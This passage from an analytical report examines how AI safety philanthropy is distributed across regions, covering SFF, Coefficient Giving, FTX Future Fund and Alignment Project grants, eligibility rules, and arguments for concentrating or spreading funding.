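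SFF also gave $1.08 million in two grants in 2024 to the International Dialogues on AI Safety and the forum that runs them. That is more than double what the Packard Foundation gave the dialogues in 2025 and 2026 combined. If all of it were counted as serving Asia, Asia's share of SFF's 2024 funding would be 2.7% by region served, but still zero by place of work.

SFF paid Western organisations to study China and to bring Chinese and Western scientists together for discussions before it paid any identifiable safety team in Asia. Legal restrictions on funding Chinese charities may explain part of this, but they don't explain why SFF funded no groups from Japan, India or Singapore before 2025.

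No grant in the five years clearly went to a Latin American organisation. Some sponsored projects have no identified country, so a small grant to the region could be among them.

### The $4 million grant to Mila

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) *Initiative Committee* records a $4,000,000 grant from Jaan Tallinn in 2024 to Mila, the AI institute in Montreal. That grant was larger than all of SFF's general-round grants to continental Europe in 2023 and 2024 combined. It funded a programme called Safe AI for Humanity, and part of it could be used for overheads. Mila received another $29,000 in a smaller round that year.

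The committee doesn't take applications. It consists of Tallinn, two SFF advisers and two to five anonymous voters, who approach people and groups they want to support. Its 28 listed gifts total $16.6 million, and none went to a payee in continental Europe.

SFF's other new programme in 2024 was a $4.1 million round for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, features built into AI chips to enforce limits on their use. It had no continental European payees either. The table shows how much the 2024 shares depend on which of these programmes the total includes.

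| Money included for 2024 | Total | Continental Europe, legal seat | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main round | $19.86m | 8.8% | 3.3% |
| Main round and hardware round | $23.96m | 7.3% | 2.8% |
| All three programmes | $40.57m | 4.3% | 12.5% |
| All three, without the $4m to Mila | $36.57m | 4.8% | 3.0% |

Most of the 2024 increase in funding for the "other countries" group (Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Israel) went to one institute, Mila. Its grant makes up 9.9% of the full 2024 total, and without it the group's share falls by three-quarters. The increase therefore doesn't mean that funding became four times as common in these countries.

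Even the 3.3% in the main round depends heavily on one grant. The evaluators recommended $32,000 for a lab at the Australian National University, but the lab had already received a speculation grant of $480,000, which it could keep. If the lab had received only the recommended amount, the group's share would have been about 1%.

The 2024 main round is the better basis for comparison with 2025, since SFF's list contains no committee gifts for 2025. The committee may have stopped giving, or its later gifts may not be on the list yet. Europe's share fell from 8.8% to 5.9% between the two main rounds, but it would appear to rise from 4.3% to 5.9% if the 2024 figure included committee gifts.

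### Coefficient Giving's grants before 2025

Coefficient's records for 2020 to 2024 can't provide a similar series. The grants found for the four regions are isolated examples, and most have no confirmed date.

Only one grant has a definite year in this period, the $25,000 given in 2023 for the ETH Zürich competition. The Talos Network's grant of almost $1.5 million dates from after July 2024, so it could belong to 2024 or 2025. Counting it in 2024 would raise Europe's documented total for that year from almost nothing to about as much as SFF's grants there.

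Several grants described earlier appear under the funder's old name, but their years are unconfirmed. They include the grants to Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, the Swiss summer camp, Epistea's conference, Cecil Abungu's African fellowship and AI Safety Argentina.

Coefficient made these grants before its large expansion in 2026, so its interest in African and Latin American training didn't begin with the larger budget. The grants are not enough to show whether that support grew, because a list compiled by searching for foreign recipients will include more grants from years with better records, even if the funder's giving didn't change.

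### Grants that cover several years

In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley about $11 million to cover five years. Databases normally record the whole sum in the year of the award, although it would come to about $2.2 million a year if spent evenly.

That choice can create a trend in another region's share. Suppose the funder's other grants totaled $50 million in each of 2021 and 2022, including $1 million each year for continental Europe. All amounts except the Berkeley grant are invented.

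| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Total, whole grant in the award year | $61.0m | $50.0m |
| Europe's share | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Total, grant spread over five years | $52.2m | $52.2m |
| Europe's share | 1.9% | 1.9% |

Counting the whole grant in 2021 makes Europe's share appear to rise by more than a fifth in a year. Spreading the grant over the years it covers removes the increase. Counting grants by award date is still useful for studying what funders decided in a particular year, but spreading them gives a better estimate of how much work a region could pay for.

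Spreading every grant over the years it covers would require knowing the length of each award. SFF's list gives only the round or year, so it doesn't show whether Mila's $4 million was for one year or several. If that grant were split equally over four years, the "other countries" share of SFF's full 2024 total would be 5.5% instead of 12.5%.

### The FTX Future Fund in 2022

The year 2022 is especially hard to compare with others because some of the grants the FTX Future Fund announced may never have reached their recipients. People behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed the fund, which opened in February 2022 and closed that November, when the exchange went bankrupt.

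The FTX Future Fund had made about $32 million in AI safety grants by August 2022, according to one estimate. That was more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave to all causes that year. The Future Fund took down its website and grant database after FTX collapsed, though copies survive. Nobody appears to have sorted the AI grants by country, so the amount that went outside the United States and United Kingdom is unknown.

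The best-known AI grants suggest that funding strongly favours American recipients. They include $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit research lab, $1.5 million for a researcher at Cornell University, $490,000 for a student programme and $250,000 for a survey by the American group AI Impacts. These four make up less than a quarter of the estimated total, so they are weak evidence about the smaller grants, which would be more likely to go to foreign recipients.

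A fifth grant, of $30,000, paid for prizes at the European Conference on Computer Vision. Classifying the grant by its title would wrongly place it in Europe, because the conference took place in Tel Aviv that year and the winners could have come from anywhere.

The recipient of an announced grant might have kept the money, returned it, or never received it. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and recipients had to return many of the donations made after about 11 August. The $32 million estimate therefore excludes grants from August onwards, but it may still include earlier promises that the fund didn't fulfil.

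Suppose the fund promised $300,000 to a group in Warsaw in June, paid $100,000 in July and collapsed before paying the rest. A total based on announcements would include $300,000 for continental Europe, three times what the group received. Without payment records for each recipient, the fund's grants belong on a separate line for 2022, outside the regional totals.

### Changes that hold under both counting rules

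Europe's rise in SFF's general rounds after 2021 doesn't depend on the counting rule or on any single grant. Combining years reduces the effect of large awards and uncertain dates.

| Period | Total | Continental Europe, average per year, legal seat | Share, legal seat | Share, place of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2021 | $24.8m | $0.05m | 0.4% | 0.4–1.7% |
| 2022–2024 | $69.3m | $1.5m | 6.7% | 4.1–8.3% |
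| 2025–2026 | $97.5m | $3.1m | 6.3% | 5.3–9.4% |

The ranges for the first two periods don't overlap. Without SecureDNA and the AI Futures Project, Europe's share for 2022 to 2024 is 4.8%, still more than ten times its share in the first period. Europe's share may have started low partly because few European AI safety groups existed in 2020, but we can't tell from SFF's records because it doesn't publish rejected applications.

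Europe's average annual funding doubled from the second period to the third when grants are counted by the recipient's legal seat, but its share stayed about the same. SFF's larger budget explains the increase. When grants are counted by where the work is done, Europe's share could have risen or fallen, because the ranges for the two periods largely overlap.

The increases in Asia and Africa are much less secure. When grants are counted by where the work is done, each region went from no identifiable AI safety grants in SFF's earlier rounds to about 1% in 2025, but each increase began with a single recipient. Africa's increase disappears when grants are counted by legal seat, because ILINA has received all its SFF money through a charity in California.

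## How the shares compare with applications, researchers and wider AI funding

A region's share of funding may be small because few people there apply, their applications fail more often, the rules exclude them, or funders never look there. A small share alone therefore doesn't show that funders pass over good projects. Funders almost never publish the figures needed to tell these causes apart. The Alignment Project, a research fund led by the British government's AI Security Institute, comes closest to doing so. It received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, and its 60 winners are in eight countries.

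Percentages and worked examples below are own calculations.

### Four explanations for the same share

In an open call, a region's share of the money is *a* × *s* × *g*, where *a* is its share of the applications, *s* is its success rate divided by the overall success rate, and *g* is its average grant divided by the overall average. In these invented examples, three different situations produce the same 3% share of the money.

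| What happened | *a* | *s* | *g* | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few people applied | 3% | 1 | 1 | 3% |
| Applications failed more often | 9% | 1/3 | 1 | 3% |
| Applicants got smaller grants | 6% | 1 | 1/2 | 3% |

Advertising the call more widely would help in the first case. In the second it might just produce more rejections.

Eligibility rules and funders' search habits are harder to detect. People who know they are ineligible rarely apply, so a restrictive rule can look like a lack of interest. A funder that finds its own grantees has no applications to count.

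| Possible cause | Data that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Few people apply | Applications per country, compared with the number of people there who do relevant work |
| Applications fail more often | Awards and rejections per country, with reviewers' scores |
| Rules exclude people | Applications rejected as ineligible, and enquiries that never became applications |
| Funders don't look there | Every group a grantmaker considered, by country, and how the grantmaker heard of it |

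Even with all these data, a lower success rate wouldn't prove bias, because the applications might be weaker or off topic. Reviewers' scores would help only if the reviewers could judge the work, which can be hard when they don't know the research community, as with the guests at the Japanese workshop.

### The Alignment Project's applications and awards

The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that researchers at 466 institutions applied, and that the institute shortlisted 101 proposals before choosing 60. The UK government's February 2026 press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, gives the number of winning countries.

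Neither announcement lists the eight countries, but recipients' locations identify three:

- The United States has winners at Yale, MIT and Stanford.
- Canada has four projects at the universities of Toronto and Alberta, described by Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*. It also has LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the Montreal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.
- Germany has a team in Tübingen, announced by the ELLIS Institute (2026).

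Britain is very probably a fourth country. The institute's full list of awardees would show which the others are, and they could include countries in Asia, Africa or Latin America.

At least 34 of the 42 countries won nothing. Whether that is a poor result depends on how many applications each country sent. The overall success rate was at most 7.5%. At that rate, a country would have a 92.5% chance of winning nothing with one application, 46% with ten and 2% with 50.

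The 34 countries without a winning application sent at least 34 applications between them, and the eight winning countries sent at least 60. The published totals don't establish anything else about the split. If there were exactly 800 applications, the success rate in the winning countries could be anything from 7.8% to 100%. If the other 34 countries sent one application each, there would be about a 7% chance of all 34 failing by luck alone. If they sent five each, luck alone would almost never produce that result, so it would need another explanation.

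Country counts don't measure how much money each country received either. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, so a country with ten of the smallest grants would receive half as much as a country with one of the largest.

About one application in eight reached the shortlist, and 59% of shortlisted proposals won funding. The timetable in the AI Security Institute's *How to apply* scheduled first-stage results for a week after the deadline. Screening hundreds of proposals that fast might favour familiar institutions, but we can't tell from the totals whether it did.

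A second set of results probably won't come soon. The February announcements promised another round in summer 2026, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely that year.

#### Who paid for the awards

The £27 million includes public, company and philanthropic money, so it can't be added to the philanthropic totals for any region. Public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia contributed, as did four AI and cloud companies and several philanthropies and investment funds. OpenAI's £5.6 million makes up about 21%. The other backers' shares are undisclosed.

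Government bodies fund all the foreign awards whose funder is known. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology is paying for five full-time researchers in Tübingen for two years. The four university projects in Canada are part of a programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, run by the research organisation CIFAR. Each gets $165,000 for one year, presumably in Canadian dollars, with a possible second year.

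Canada's success may partly reflect a Canadian funder's membership in the coalition. Each funder could score applications by its own criteria, and CIFAR's money went to researchers in Canada. Applicants in Kenya or Brazil had no funder from their own country among the backers. They could still win money from the others, but an international call may give an advantage to applicants from countries whose governments help fund it.

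### Other calls and the missing count of researchers

Two smaller private calls had similar success rates, according to Manifund, but neither has a breakdown by country. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports research on AI systems that accept correction from people.

| Call | Applications | Awards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | More than 800 | 60 | At most 7.5% |
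| grantmaking.ai, first round | 581 | 33 | 5.7% |
| Corrigibility Research Fund, first round | More than 100 | 8 | Less than 8% |

At these rates, even a fairly large group's success rate is weak evidence about fairness. A region with 100 applications and only three awards would have less than half the Alignment Project's average success rate, but chance alone would produce a result at least that poor about one time in 19.

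In the grantmaking.ai round, reviewers endorsed 91 projects, and the $1 million funded 33 of them. If some of the unfunded projects were from the four regions, the final cut would explain those regions' absence from the grants better than a lack of good applicants would. Publishing the countries of all the endorsed projects would show whether this happened.

The shares could also be compared with the number of people already working on AI safety in each country, but no reliable count seems to exist for 2025 or 2026. The 466 institutions in the Alignment Project show that there is interest in AI safety in 42 countries, but not how many people work on it, since an institution may have one interested professor or fifty.

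Publications are a poor substitute, and the comparison depends heavily on the denominator. African researchers contribute less than 0.05% of publications at AI conferences, according to Okolo (2025) in *A new writing series*, an introduction to essays on AI safety outside the West. Africa received 1.1% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) 2025 round by place of work, more than 20 times its share of the publications. But Africa has almost a fifth of the world's people, so it received roughly a seventeenth of what an equal split by population would have given it.

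Neither comparison shows whether 1.1% is too little. Okolo's figure covers AI research in general, and population overstates the number of possible grantees because few people anywhere are trained to work on AI safety. Counts of papers or researchers also depend partly on past funding. A region that gets no money will have few researchers, which will then appear to justify giving it none. The number of people who finish introductory courses would be a better measure, because those courses cost little to run. Training organisations such as BlueDot could publish that number by country.

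### Rules about who can apply

Some programmes exclude most of the world outright, and others let anyone apply but set conditions that are harder for new groups to meet.

| Programme | Who can benefit | Size | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor AI Safety Fund | Applicants in the US or UK | $5m | Company |
| AI Forge | US universities | About $1.5m per award | US government |
| Nvidia's commitment of October 2026 | UK research on the safety and security of AI agents | Computing power valued at $250m over five years | Company, in kind |
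| Alignment Project | Researchers worldwide, after checks | £27m | Mixed |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Applicants worldwide | €50m over three to seven years | Private foundation |

Mercor pays universities, nonprofits, public benefit corporations and small start-ups rather than individuals, so in practice its rule also applies to the institution. An Indian researcher would first need a post in Britain or the United States.

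However, outright national limits affect little of the private giving counted here. Mercor's $5 million is about 0.3% of what the funders in the opening table expect to give in 2026. Legal restrictions matter more for some countries, such as China and India. Such restrictions don't explain why Coefficient Giving's checkable records contain so few grants to most of Africa, Latin America and the rest of Asia.

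The Alignment Project shows how an open call can still favour established institutions. The rules in the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) allowed applicants of any nationality but required the lead applicant to have an employment contract with the host organisation for the whole grant, so doctoral students without one couldn't lead a project. The institute said it might match independent researchers with a host.

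The host also had to pass a check of its finances. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after the host reports progress. On a £300,000 grant spread evenly over a year, a host would have to cover £25,000 of costs before the first payment, and more if the payment came late. A university can do that, but a volunteer group like AI Safety East Africa probably couldn't without an advance payment, which the institute allows in exceptional cases.

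The grants also couldn't pay for staff training, because the institute expected teams to have the necessary skills already, and it told career changers that they were less likely to be approved without evidence of relevant work. These conditions are sensible for a research fund, but they mean it can't be the first source of money in a country with no AI safety groups. The institute's earlier Challenge Fund was narrower still, open only to universities and nonprofits, in Britain or abroad, according to its grants page.

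#### How much of the money is open to applications

Funders give most of the private money in the field without requiring a general application. On 1 November 2026, Manifund listed six of the 13 funders in the opening table as accepting general applications: SFF, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, GTR, Manifund itself and the Transformative AI Fund.

| Way in | Expected giving in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
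| General applications | $142m | 8% |
| Coefficient Giving, with open calls for particular kinds of work | $1,000m | 54% |
| No general applications and no open call on that date | $710m | 38% |

These sums have the same uncertainties as the opening table. The last group can also change quickly. Schmidt Sciences, for instance, ran three AI safety calls earlier in the year. Coefficient's capacity-building team accepts general applications for work that fits none of its programmes, so the sum in the first row is somewhat too low.

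Still, funders' own searches for grantees probably affect the regional shares more than formal eligibility does. Records of the groups Coefficient's staff considered and rejected would be better evidence of its geographic reach than a list of countries where it is willing to make grants.

### What a wider definition adds

Broadening the definition of AI safety to include discrimination, privacy and AI's effects on democracy adds different donors and many more organisations.

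In private philanthropy, for example, the European AI & Society Fund pooled money from 14 foundations in 2023 and supported 30 civil society organisations, according to its *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023). By comparison, six charities legally based in continental Europe received money in SFF's 2025 round. The European fund's grantees relied heavily on the Open Society Foundations, Bosch and Luminate, none of which is in the opening table.

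A wider definition that included all civil society work on AI would raise the amount for continental Europe, but perhaps not its share, because the American total would rise too. An expert at the MacArthur Foundation told the fund that American foundations had supported such work for longer and more substantially than European ones. The review gives no regional totals, so the effect on continental Europe's share is unknown.

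Public money should be counted separately from philanthropy. The fund's review describes a €16 million EU call for work on citizens' rights, which had five priorities, including protecting rights in the digital age. An equal split would give that priority €3.2 million, more than SFF recommended for all continental European charities in 2025. But some of the fund's grantees found that the European Commission's paperwork made applying not worth the effort, so public money isn't a simple replacement for private grants.

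Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public agency, supports research on AI for development in poorer countries. Its grants also belong under public funding, however useful the work is to AI safety. Counting them as philanthropy would overstate private donors' interest in Africa.

Okolo argues for widening the definition of AI safety. She thinks the field gives too much weight to speculative catastrophes and too little to present harms, and that its tests assume the English language and American knowledge. She counts testing AI models in African languages or Quechua as contributing to safety. If donors agreed, many universities and language projects in the four regions would become possible recipients.

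A definition of AI safety funding can be too wide to measure safety. Okolo mentions $500 million that the United Arab Emirates has invested in AI research, infrastructure and development, which is more than Coefficient and SFF together gave in 2025. Including it would put Asia ahead of the United States and Britain combined in those records, but would add no money for reducing risks.

### The case for concentrating the money

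Being close to the leading AI developers helps researchers hire experienced people and learn which safety methods the companies would use. The UK government makes a similar argument for Britain, citing its AI companies, its research institutions and four of the world's top ten universities. The argument is strong for work on unreleased models, which developers share with few outsiders.

The case for being near a developer is weaker for theory, or for experiments on models that anyone can use. The Alignment Project offers winners computing power and expert advice wherever they work, so some of the benefits of being near a developer can evidently be provided abroad. The Tübingen team will use its grant to study whether AI models can tell when people are testing them.

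A second argument is that if most of the leading developers are American, a law passed in Washington may reduce risk more than laws in twenty smaller countries. A donor who wants to influence that law has good reason to hire people who know Congress.

The same reasoning supports funding work in Brussels, because the EU has its own AI law and a large market, and work on China, which has leading developers. A donor who followed it would probably spread policy grants more evenly than Coefficient did in the few 2025 grants that can be checked, none of which went to an institute in Brussels. Okolo counts at least ten countries in Southeast Asia with national AI policies or strategies. Those policies matter to residents but give their governments little direct control over developers in California.

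Money also goes to known organisations because experienced grantmakers are scarce. Manifund counts 43 Coefficient grant staff on AI-focused teams. If they handled all of the $1 billion planned for 2026, each would have to place about $23 million. This overstates their load because the plan also covers other catastrophic risks, but a $77,000 grant like the one for AI Safety Argentina would still be a tiny part of one person's annual budget, and could take as long to investigate as a grant many times larger.

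Funders can get around this by giving a larger sum to someone who knows the region and can make small grants there. Coefficient already does something similar with BlueDot. But local regrantors also have friends and blind spots, and few people in a new community may be able to judge applications without a conflict of interest.

### The case for spreading it

If talent is more widely spread than money, the best unfunded person in a neglected country may be better than the last person funded in Berkeley. Lower costs strengthen the case for funding people in such countries. The Long-Term Future Fund supported a learner in Buenos Aires for about an eighth of the monthly cost of another learner. Even if the Buenos Aires learner were half as likely to produce useful work, each dollar spent there would be expected to produce about four times as much of it.

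That calculation assumes that money is the scarce resource. If experienced supervisors are scarcer, a low-paid researcher with no mentor may achieve little, and it could be better to pay for them to fly to London. As annual budgets pass $1 billion, finding good people becomes a more important reason to fund work abroad, and low costs become a less important one. Some of these people can't get visas, so funders can't always move them all to a few cities.

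Okolo argues from regional needs, saying that governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America are buying AI systems built mostly elsewhere, which the developers may not have tested with local languages and institutions. Local researchers are more likely to notice when these systems fail.

Donors concerned with catastrophic risks can reply that governments and development agencies should pay for this work. That is reasonable for a badly translated public service, but less convincing for safeguards against dangerous uses of AI. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon can ask in whichever language the safeguards handle worst, so testing in more languages protects people everywhere, including in the donor's own country.

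The last argument concerns grantmakers' networks. Grantees of the European AI & Society Fund said many of them had trouble getting introduced to invitation-only funders. The Alignment Project's seven expert advisers also work in only a few places. Five are at American universities or research groups, one is in Montreal, and one is at Google DeepMind. They advise on the project's direction, while separate reviewers and a board assessed the proposals, so their affiliations don't explain who won funding.

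One argument for relying on these networks is that a trusted colleague's recommendation is informative, especially about someone with no publications. The Alignment Project accepted applications from anywhere in the world and chose winners in only eight countries, but this is limited evidence for the networks because applicants' chances depended on experience and a suitable employer, both of which earlier funding helps to provide. A fairer test would give a few regrantors in Nairobi, Jakarta and São Paulo enough money for several dozen first grants, then compare the recipients' results after two or three years with those of similar beginners in London and Berkeley.
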